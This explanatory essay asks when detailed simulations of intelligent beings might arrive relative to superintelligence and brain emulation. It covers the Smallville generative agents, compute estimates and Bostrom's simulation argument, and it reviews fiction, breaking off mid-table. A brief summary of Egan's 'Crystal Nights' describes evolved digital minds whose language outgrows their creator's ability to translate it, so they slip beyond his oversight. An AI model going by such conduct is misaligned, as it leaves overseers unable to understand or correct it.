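# When detailed simulations of intelligent beings could arrive, relative to superintelligence and brain emulation

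## What counts as a detailed simulation of an intelligent being?

A detailed simulation of an intelligent being is a computer-run world or scene with at least one inhabitant that perceives, reasons and acts within it. Films such as *The Matrix* made the idea familiar, and philosophers use it to ask whether our own world could be a simulation. Such a simulation might have to wait until somebody can copy a human brain into software or build an AI far more capable than people, or it might need neither. Which of these is true depends largely on what counts as a simulation of an intelligent being, as a small example from 2023 shows.

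*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a village of twenty-five characters in a simple video-game world, with a café, a bar, a school and a pharmacy. A large language model (an AI system that learns from a large amount of text to produce more of it) generates what each character does and says, starting from a one-paragraph description. One morning John Lin, who keeps the pharmacy, showers, eats breakfast, checks the news and asks his son Eddy what he is working on. Eddy says he is composing music for a class, and John tells his wife Mei this when she gets up and asks about Eddy. By nine John is behind his counter. The researchers also gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and Maria a crush on Klaus, but scripted nothing else. Isabella invited people and decorated the café, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five characters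 turned up at the right time.

Park and colleagues lean towards calling this a cartoon. In a footnote, they compare the characters to "animated Disney characters", deny that they have genuine agency, and explain that verbs such as "wakes" are shorthand. But a cartoon character does what the animator drew, whatever happens around it, whereas Isabella can react to changes in Smallville. If a user changes the status of her stove to "burning", she immediately goes to turn it off and makes her breakfast again.

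The software behind this is fairly simple. It keeps a written log of everything a character has perceived. Before the character acts, the software scores each entry for how recent it is, how important it is (the language model gives a rating from 1, for brushing teeth, to 10, for a break-up) and how relevant it is to the present situation. It adds the three scores with equal weight and passes the top entries to the model. Two or three times a day, the model also draws general conclusions from the log and adds them to it, which changes how the character behaves. When the researchers asked Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the version without this step named Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he only sees in passing, while the version with it named Maria, who shares his interest in research.

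This is at least a minimal kind of perceiving, reasoning and acting, and it distinguishes Smallville from a cartoon. Later simulated towns are more elaborate. In 2026 the New York company Emergence AI ran five identical towns for fifteen days, each with ten characters who could earn a living, steal, and vote on their own laws, according to *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

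### Simulations, emulations and minds

*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) uses "simulation" broadly, for any system that somebody designs and creates to model another process. People who want to copy brains use the word more narrowly, in contrast to "emulation". They take this distinction from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), the roadmap that set the field's terms. It defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results and an emulation as mimicking the internal causes of those results.

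Sandberg and Bostrom also give stricter definitions. Suppose a system takes input I, updates its state x by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its state also changes by f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require in practice only that the copy behave within the range expected of the original.

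A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. It is also called an "upload" or, by the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "whole" at 90% of the brain's neurons. An emulated brain living in a virtual room is still a detailed simulation in the broad sense of the word.

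*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. One respondent still asked whether AGI already existed. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions of superintelligence, including the common one of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An AI could outperform every individual human and still not meet the stricter definition, so a forecast that simulations will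 come "before superintelligence" can be right on one definition and wrong on the other.

Neither term refers to experience. Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. A system can be a digital mind without being an AGI, or the reverse. Moral status is a separate property. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. For example, an animal has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

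### Five routes to a simulated being

An intelligent being could come to exist inside a computer in at least five ways, which differ greatly in the earlier technology they require.

1. Somebody could scan a brain, run the emulation, and connect it to a virtual body in a virtual place. This needs brain emulation by definition. It does not strictly need superintelligence, because, as Sandberg and Bostrom argue, the builders need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which they change, and comparatively little understanding of how the whole produces thought. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* nonetheless expects advanced AI to come first and to speed up the neuroscience.

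2. Engineers could train an AI agent by trial and error inside a virtual world. This needs neither emulation nor superintelligence, and agents of a narrow sort already exist: AlphaStar reached superhuman play in the game StarCraft, and OpenAI Five did so in Dota 2. Those games have a clear winner, though, and ordinary village life supplies no score to learn from. An agent with the full breadth of a human would amount to an AGI. Saad adds that training such agents costs a lot but running them costs relatively little, so a crowd could follow soon after the first.

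3. A language model could voice a character, as in Smallville. This needs neither technology, and it has been possible since 2023 at the latest. The character and the model are different things: a single model, a version of ChatGPT, produced John, Mei, Isabella and everyone else in the village.

4. A creature could evolve inside the simulation. A programmer would fill a world with simple self-copying programs and leave variation and selection to work on them. Nobody would have to scan a brain or design a mind, so in principle this too needs neither technology. The difficulty is the computing bill, since natural evolution took billions of years and a whole planet to arrive at humans, and it may be that only a far more advanced civilisation could pay it. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents had a cheaper relative in mind, in which AI systems learn in complex environments with rare and delayed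 rewards and so face pressures like those that shaped animal minds.

5. A powerful AI could build a model of a person in the course of its own reasoning, for instance to predict what that person will do. If the model were detailed enough, it might itself be someone, which is the worry behind Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime". No brain scan is necessary. Superintelligence, or something near it, probably is, because a weaker system's picture of a person would be too sketchy to qualify.

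So only the emulated brain requires emulation, and only the person modelled inside an AI depends heavily on superintelligence. The routes can also mix. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2012 scenario from Marcus Hutter in which digital intelligences live in a purely computational world and keep improving it, and their main tie to the physical world is their demand for more computing power. The inhabitants become superintelligent over time, so it is hard to say whether superintelligence comes before or after the simulation.

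### Three kinds of detail

"Detailed", like "simulation", is ambiguous. It can describe the simulated world, the inner workings of the mind, or the accuracy of the outward behaviour, and progress on one of these brings surprisingly little progress on the others.

Video games can show a detailed world while simulating very little of the people in it. Cold Takes gives the example of Jerry Rice, an American football player who appeared as a character in *Madden NFL 98*. The game's Rice ran, caught and dropped the ball roughly as the real one would. Later games made the players and pitch look far more realistic, but no version of Rice could joke with his children or file his taxes. Much of the visible detail also takes little computation. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) notes that a game generates only the wall textures somebody is looking at,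 so a world can look far more complete than what the computer has worked out. In Smallville, by contrast, the conversations are the most lifelike part, while the people are small flat sprites and the stove's state is described in words.

The simulations with the most detailed inner workings come from neuroscience. Researchers have a complete connectome of the adult fruit fly, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models based on this connectome that span the whole brain and correctly predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. No language-model character is based on anything comparable. But these fly models cover only a small part of a fly's behaviour, and researchers do not yet routinely give brain models a body or surroundings to interact with.

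A system can reproduce a person's behaviour accurately without simulating a virtual world or containing anything that resembles the person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

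Accuracy also requires an original to compare against. Emulations and AI models of particular people have one, but John Lin doesn't and an evolved creature wouldn't, so the most we can ask of John individually is that he be believable. The village as a whole can be given a harder test, whether it behaves as real communities do, but simulations have a shaky record on that test. A review of 576 simulations, described in Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), found that models could often guess what the researchers were studying, and that some of the group behaviour disappeared or reversed in reruns.

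### Three arrivals

People who ask when simulations will arrive tend to treat at least three separate events as one: the arrival of a rich simulated world, of an intelligent inhabitant, and of a conscious inhabitant.

Games have simulated increasingly rich worlds for decades, and there is no obvious threshold at which a world becomes rich enough. Whether an inhabitant counts as intelligent depends on the standard used. Smallville's inhabitants meet a low standard. An AGI-level standard would require an inhabitant to be able to do nearly any job a person can.

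Consciousness is the hard case because behaviour may not show whether a simulation has it. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success criteria for emulation has separate entries for a copy that can fill a human social role, such as holding down a job, and a copy with subjective experience. They declined to analyse either, and thought it unclear how the two relate. According to *Replication Ethics* (2017), even a working emulation of a human brain would not have to be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The view in Cold Takes is that a sufficiently accurate copy would be conscious. Theories of consciousness differ on this. Turchin and colleagues consider simulations built around one conscious person, in which everyone else could be unconscious.

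Saad's estimates suggest that large social simulations could arrive long before ones with conscious minds. If neither catastrophe nor strict regulation halts technological progress, he thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. He gives only about a 60% chance that such simulations with conscious minds will even become feasible. These are one philosopher's judgements, but it seems right that the first is more likely, since it requires little more than scaling up existing technology, while the second depends on an unsolved problem.

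Which arrival date matters depends on whether the simulated beings need to be conscious for the question at hand. Cold Takes notes that unconscious copies of people could still do an enormous amount of work. They could also teach us about human behaviour. Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we are simulated ourselves, requires the simulated beings to be conscious, and so does most of the worry about cruelty to them.

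A forecast date is close to useless unless we know which kind of simulation it refers to. In Caviola and Saad's survey, which ran in early 2025, the median respondent gave even odds that a digital mind would exist by 2050. That is not a forecast of simulated towns, which had already existed for two years. Nor does John Lin's simulated breakfast show that conscious simulations have arrived. One respondent recalled that people expected digital minds to come before AGI until language models appeared, and now expect the reverse. The respondent suspected that this was perhaps only because the machines improved gradually and people kept raising their standard for consciousness.

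## What would have to be in place before one could be run?

Someone could run such a simulation if they had enough computing power, a mind to simulate, a world for it to live in and a reason to pay, and if nobody stopped them. Most published calculations concern computing power. Lack of it is a serious obstacle to very large projects such as replaying the whole of human history or evolving intelligence from scratch. Existing data centres are probably already big enough to simulate a village of human-like minds, but there is not yet a way to make the minds.

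### The computing needed for one mind

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took the computing a program needs to enhance contrast as the retina does and scaled it up to the whole brain. The high figure comes from multiplying the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) by how often they fire.

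Joseph Carlsmith compared several such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per synapse per second and by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

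This claim is about the hardware needed to match what a brain can do, and it assumes that somebody has the right software. Copying a particular brain could take far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated about 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of neurons and their spikes, and 10^22 if the model includes the electrical behaviour inside each cell. So it makes sense to do any calculation twice, once with 10^15 FLOP/s and once with 10^19.

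### Bostrom's estimate for all of human history

An ancestor simulation, in Bostrom's sense, is a simulation of the mental history of a civilisation's forebears, detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious. He estimates the cost of ours in a footnote:

1. About 100 billion people have lived.
2. They lived for 50 years on average.
3. A year has about 30 million seconds, so an average life lasts 1.5 billion seconds, and all the lives together last 1.5 × 10^20 seconds.
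4. Each of those seconds costs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations.

Bostrom gives the total as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but his own factors multiply to 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, fifteen times higher at both ends.

He compares the total with a computer the mass of a large planet, which by a rough estimate he cites could perform 10^42 operations per second using nanotechnology that engineers have designed on paper. He writes that this computer could run the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected figures, it would need up to fifteen millionths. The difference would matter to anyone with a smaller computer, but it doesn't affect his argument, and he says himself that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much.

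The estimate covers brains and almost nothing else. Bostrom thinks this is reasonable because the simulators only have to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. Distant stars need only the few properties that people can observe from Earth or from a spacecraft. Buildings and furniture in inhabited places may have to be simulated continuously, but their atoms don't, because a person looking through an electron microscope usually can't check the image against unobserved parts of the microscopic world.

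For this to work, the simulators must know when somebody is about to look. Bostrom points out that they would be running everyone's brain anyway, so they could track what each person believes and fill in the view through the microscope when needed. If they made a mistake, they could edit the memory of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and try again. Supplying sensory input also takes little computing compared with simulating the brain, since a person takes in at most about 10^8 bits per second.

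### The same calculation with today's chips

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this equivalence is based on the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. Dividing by 8 gives about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for one H100, or about 4 × 10^22 for all 20 million.

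If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough to run 40 million minds at once. The full ancestor simulation would need 1.5 × 10^20 × 10^15 = 1.5 × 10^35 operations, which would take all the chips about 120,000 years.

However, the total computing capacity of the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If it kept growing at that rate from the end of 2025, the stock could run the simulation in a single year by about 2038. The table also shows what happens if growth slows to a doubling every two and a half years, which is roughly the rate at which chips have improved per dollar. One might expect that slower growth in the long run if spending stopped rising.

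| | 10^15 FLOP/s per mind | 10^19 FLOP/s per mind |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the chips sold by end-2025 could run at once | 40 million | 4,000 |
| Time those chips would need for all of human history | 120,000 years | 1.2 billion years |
| When it would fit into one year, at 2.6-fold annual growth | 2038 | 2047 |
| When it would fit into one year, doubling every 2.5 years | 2068 | 2101 |

If every mind took 10,000 times more computation to simulate, the simulation would be delayed by less than ten years under fast growth in computing capacity, but by 33 years under slow growth. The growth rate therefore matters at least as much as the neuroscience, and it is hard to predict. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The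 Epoch Brief*, note that some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Errors in the starting figure matter much less. The top of Epoch AI's range for chip sales is typically about twice the bottom, a difference of less than a year's growth. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were installed and running at the end of 2025, and real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 50 million by the end of the year, enough for 100 million minds at the lower estimate of compute per mind. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) provides a rough check. It reports that the largest data centres hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a total of 44 million, although the 12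 million includes sites still under construction.

Electricity is the best reason to doubt the 2038 date. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that by late 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, and leading chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Starting from 20 gigawatts, multiplying the computing by 120,000 and allowing for twelve years of these efficiency gains gives about 40 terawatts, around twice humanity's current total energy use. The more demanding simulation in 2047 would need nearly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Money would probably run out earlier. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and argues that the fastest-growing developers could keep up their pace for long only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy. So a complete ancestor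 simulation probably has to wait for much better hardware or an economy very unlike ours.

The hardware to simulate a village of 25 minds already exists, whether each mind takes 10^15 or 10^19 FLOP/s. At the lower figure, the simulation would need about 13 H100s, which would cost around $440,000 at the chip's 2022 price of $34,000. At the higher figure, it would need about 125,000 H100s, less than half of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI.

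The chips also complicate Bostrom's claim that brains account for most of the computation. He makes an exception for computers, because people design them to use microscopic processes that nobody watches and then check the results, so a simulator must work out what every logic element does. He thought this was not a problem because the computing power of 2003 was negligible by the standards of an advanced civilisation. But eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s come to 8 × 10^24 operations per second, only 200 times what the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can do. An 8-bit multiplication involves a few hundred logic gates, so simulating those chips gate by gate could take about as much computation as simulating all the living brains. The simulators could avoid most of this by doing the chips' arithmetic directly on their own machines, and the problem arises only in the last few years of history.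 Still, anyone continuing the simulation past the present could not assume that the surroundings need almost no computation.

### Evolving a mind from scratch

If intelligence evolved from simple self-copying programs, the simulation would necessarily come before the advanced AI, because the AI would develop inside it.

Simulated evolution already works on a small scale. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied self-copying programs that received extra running time for performing logical operations. The hardest operation, comparing two numbers bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. So evolution inside a computer can build complicated abilities, but it needs an environment that rewards the intermediate steps.

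Getting from there to intelligence could take an extraordinary amount of computing power. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects have 10^24 neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to include other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. To run 10^25 such neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and the highest is a hundred times the output of Bostrom's planet-sized computer.

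Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might transform the economy, gives a lower figure. It estimates that all the nervous systems on Earth together did about 10^25 FLOP/s for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 operations. This is still nearly 700,000 times the computation needed for the ancestor simulation at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 80 billion years to do it. If their number could keep growing 2.6-fold a year, they could do Cotra's total within a single year in about 2052, and the totals in Shulman and Bostrom's range between 2046 and 2077, but the electricity would run out long before then.

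These figures might be much too high. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the competition between parasites and immune systems. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, start with larger brains, or let the creatures learn during their lives. With enough of these shortcuts, though, simulating evolution becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary AI training.

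They might also be too low. Evolution produced intelligent life here, but we would observe that however rarely it happens, because only intelligent creatures can ask the question. Perhaps evolution on a planet like ours usually gets no further than insects, and a programmer would have to run the whole experiment many times. Shulman and Bostrom think that animals such as octopuses and crows, which evolved to be fairly clever independently, count against some of the pessimistic possibilities. But they can't rule out a very unlikely step between such animals and humans.

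AI developers have used far less computation than the evolutionary route would need. All the chips in the world at the end of 2025 could do about 10^30 operations in a year, and developers had trained their language models with only part of that. The evolutionary route is the clearest case in which a detailed simulation would precede advanced AI, but it is also the route least likely to lead to advanced AI first.

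### A mind, a world, a buyer and permission

For three of the other routes, the main obstacle is obtaining the mind itself. Brain emulation needs a scan of a human brain detailed enough to run, and no such scan exists. The chips for training agents in a virtual world can be bought, but nobody knows which tasks and rewards would produce a whole person rather than an agent that only excels at a game like StarCraft. Modelling a person inside an AI's own reasoning requires a powerful AI first.

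Characters voiced by language models already have their "mind", at least by the standard that Smallville meets, so their main limit is money. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of words) per second at the end of 2025 if they all ran one large open model. If each character produced 35 tokens per second continuously, which is much faster than anybody talks, this would support between 14 million and 570 million characters. The low figure assumes that the model has to take 128,000 tokens of text into account for each reply and the high one assumes 8,000, so characters with long memories need much more computing power than those with short memories.

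Figures in the same article can be used to estimate the price. Some software engineers at Apple may reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. A character that produced text nonstop would use 3 million tokens a day, which would cost roughly $36 to $180, or $900 to $4,500 a day for a village of 25. A university could afford that for an experiment, but a game company might not want to pay it for every customer. Epoch AI also suggests that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, in which case anyone running a simulated village will have to compete with software engineers for chips. Capacity may grow faster than that for a while. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the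 world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

The hardware price of a mind as capable as a human's depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one mind would need half an H100 GPU, which would cost about $17,000. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it would need about 5,000 H100s, or $170 million. Employers would buy many minds at $17,000 each, but hardly any at $170 million.

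The simulated world is usually the easy part. Smallville's was very crude, and an emulated person could live in something like a good video game, given a simulated body and senses. A person modelled inside an AI needs only the surroundings the AI imagines. But a simple world is a problem for creatures that evolve or learn in it, because they come to depend on its flaws. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would walk, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over. Bostrom's method of filling in details only where someone looks relies on the inhabitants living ordinary human lives, whereas evolution effectively searches for errors throughout the physics.

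Permission is not currently a limiting factor on any route. Several governments impose requirements on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but these rules were not written with simulated people in mind. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness. Such a ban would be easiest to enforce against brain emulation, which needs a laboratory and a person's brain. It would be very hard to enforce against minds that form inside an AI's reasoning, since the company running the AI might not know they existed.

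### Does the simulation argument need a posthuman stage?

Bostrom did his arithmetic in order to argue about our own situation. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics and its resources allow. His argument is that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
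3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, i the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as one real history, so the simulated fraction of all people is piN / (piN + 1). With a planet-sized computer, N could be enormous. If only one civilisation in a thousand became posthuman and was interested, and each of these ran a million simulations, 99.9% of people would be simulated. The fraction stays small only if p or i is nearly zero, and these are the first two options.

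Bostrom adds a principle of indifference to get from there to a view about ourselves: if you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and have no other evidence about which group you are in, you should give probability x to being simulated. He also assumes substrate independence, the thesis that minds can run on any material that carries out the right processes. He suggests spreading our confidence roughly evenly over the three options, rather than concluding that we are simulated.

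If a civilisation like ours could run simulations of conscious people in a few decades, without first becoming posthuman, the first option is much harder to believe. Originally, it could be true if nearly all civilisations died out at some point in the thousands or millions of years before they matured. With simulations possible this early, nearly all of them would have to die out within about a century of inventing computers.

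The third option does not become correspondingly more likely, however, because early simulations would be small. Suppose we used every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 to run 40 million conscious people through lives of 50 years. They would make up 0.04% of everyone who had ever lived, simulated or not. If one civilisation in ten ran ten full ancestor simulations, half of all people would be simulated, which is still far from "almost everyone". The posthuman stage matters to the argument mainly because it would allow a very large number of simulations (N). Cheap early simulations would show that simulating people is possible, but the conclusion would still depend on what much richer civilisations choose to do later.

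They would also be evidence about those choices. Bostrom says that if we ever run ancestor simulations ourselves, this will count strongly against the first two options and leave us with the third. The astronomer David Kipping, though otherwise sceptical, agrees in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020). He starts with even odds that nobody ever runs such simulations, and finds that the probability that we are simulated then stays below 50% however large N is. That result depends on his starting odds, and somebody who thought simulations were 90% likely to happen would get a much higher probability. Bostrom's suggestion of roughly a third for each option is below Kipping's limit anyway.

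Other critics attack the principle of indifference. Brian Weatherson argues in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that we may have evidence that simulated people lack. If I really see a table, my evidence may differ from that of someone who only seems to see one, even if neither of us could tell the difference. Bostrom replied in 2005 that the traditional worry that we might be brains in vats relies only on our experiences not ruling it out, while his argument uses our ordinary beliefs about technology to give reasons to think there may be many simulated people. The reply seems right, because someone who learned that 99% of people who seem to see tables are simulated could hardly ignore it.

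Jonathan Birch's objection in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2013) is harder to answer. Bostrom needs us to trust our evidence about how powerful computers can become while doubting our evidence that we are made of flesh and blood. But if we are simulated, our evidence about computers comes from inside the simulation, and the simulators' world may have quite different physics. The usual reply is that if we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is good and one of the three options follows from it, and if we are, the third option is presumably true. This defends the claim that at least one option holds, but it doesn't show how to divide our confidence between them, which was Birch's main target.

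The argument's formula also has a gap, because it treats civilisations that run simulations as having histories of typical size. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), by Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, points out that most people could still be unsimulated if the civilisations that run no simulations had vastly larger populations than the others. One can close the gap by assuming that the difference is not so extreme, which is a very mild assumption when N is in the billions. But when a civilisation like ours can run only ten simulations, a tenfold difference in population is enough to change the answer.

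## In what order did novelists and futurists expect these technologies?

Bostrom expected simulated people to come late, from a civilisation rich enough to turn a planet into a computer. Several novelists had them built much earlier and for humbler reasons, such as market research. Other writers expected copies of human brains to come first, and futurists disagreed about the order too. The motive affects the order, because invented people will do for experiments on a crowd, but anyone who wants to live on after death needs a copy of their own brain.

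### Stories in which simulated people come first

In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), the scientist Hannon Fuller builds a computer model of a city so that companies can do market research without opinion polls. The inhabitants are conscious, and all but one of them think their city is real. Fuller does this without scanning anyone's brain or building a superintelligence. Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World", from the 1950s, has a similar motive, with advertisers testing campaigns on a town that keeps reliving 15 June. Galouye got the motive right, since researchers now use characters voiced by language models in place of people in social research. But he assumed that simulated customers would behave like real ones, and today's simulated people often behave differently from real people.

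The Polish writer Stanisław Lem returned to the idea several times. His "Non Serviam" (1971) is a review of an imaginary book about "personetics", the science of creating people inside computers. Its practitioners can prepare a world for their "personoids" in a couple of hours. Four to seven personoids are best for developing speech, and up to a thousand can fit. Their world stays indefinite until they act in it, which resembles the shortcut Bostrom proposed in 2003. The personoids debate whether they owe anything to a creator they can't detect. That creator, Professor Dobb, expects his university to stop paying the electricity bill one day, which would end their world.

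Lem's "The Seventh Sally" (1965) has a different order, with the superhuman builder existing before the simulation, as in *The Matrix*. Trurl, a robot who can construct practically anything, builds a miniature kingdom for a deposed tyrant, so that the tyrant can go on oppressing subjects without harming anybody. Trurl's friend Klapaucius objects that subjects who suffer so convincingly really are suffering.

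Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about "digients", simulated creatures with rudimentary speech that a company sells as virtual pets. Their owners bring them up over many years. Chiang's characters find no shortcut to a mature mind, because twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years of experience. This was a reasonable view in 2010, but language models have since acquired a lot of common sense in months by training on what millions of people wrote about their own experience.

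In Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), superintelligence develops inside a simulation. The billionaire Daniel Cliff owns an extraordinarily fast processor and tries to hire the AI researcher Julie Dehghani. She tells him that faster hardware alone won't produce AI. Cliff replies that evolution made the only conscious minds we know of, and that he wants to repeat it with more careful selection. She refuses to take part because of the suffering this would involve.

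He goes ahead without her. His staff evolve crab-like creatures called Phites, and at one point they erase ten million and keep a few thousand promising ones. Cliff repeatedly starves the Phites to encourage intelligence. When they learn to talk, he finds grief among their topics and abolishes death. Later the Phites improve their own brains, and their new language becomes too complex for his software to translate. He wants them as allies in a coming war, because he believes that whoever gets superhuman AI first will rule everyone else. According to a review quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), he succeeds, but the result is not what he expected.

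For the story to work as a forecast, Cliff would need either a processor that reached at least the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to repeat evolution, or a method of breeding far more efficient than nature's.

### Stories in which uploads come first

Egan had used nearly the opposite order in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). Doctors' simulations of the body become more complete until they include the brain, producing "Copies", conscious emulations of particular people. Most of the central Copies were dying billionaires. Even a rich Copy runs at least seventeen times slower than real time, and poor ones must move around the world to wherever computing is cheapest that day. The software simulates only the Copies in full and simplifies everything else. For example, it reduces a mirror that nobody is looking at to a single number for how well it reflects.

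Intelligent creatures evolve much later, in a simulated chemistry called the Autoverse. They live in swarms, like insects, and together they become cleverer than the whole city of Copies. In 2007 Egan wrote in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, that he most regretted the book's uncritical treatment of the evolution of intelligent life. He had come to think that anyone who actually did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would live and die along the way. A year later, in *Crystal Nights*, he gave Dehghani much the same argument. If many people agree with him, the evolutionary route faces a moral obstacle as well as needing an enormous amount of computation.

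In Egan's novel, people become uploads to save themselves, whereas in "Lena" (2021), by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, uploads are workers. Belkin's 2026 essay *Lena, or the road not taken* summarizes the plot. In 2031, Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person to have his brain scanned and put online as a file that anyone can run. Eventually millions of copies of him are running at once. Uploads drive vehicles, write reports and translate, and their operators can make them comply. The story isn't simply a prediction. The MetaFilter discussion *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) links to a later piece in which qntm says that "Lena" isn't about uploading. One participant in the discussion had noticed that readers argued about hypothetical uploads and barely mentioned the story's commentary on the present.

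The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023) also begins with forced labour. Technology companies upload people, sometimes by kidnapping them, and wipe their memories so that they keep working. Later, other digital minds appear, including one that forms from the remains of two uploads and a government antivirus program that becomes sentient. Centuries later, the heroine, Maddie, has built a power plant around a star and oversees billions of simulated worlds, in which she re-creates the events of her own life to bring back a man she loved. This is the only one of these stories that ends with something like Bostrom's ancestor simulations.

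| Work | Year | What comes first | Why somebody runs the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulacron-3* | 1964 | A simulated city | Market research |
| "The Seventh Sally" | 1965 | Superhuman robots | To give a deposed tyrant some subjects |
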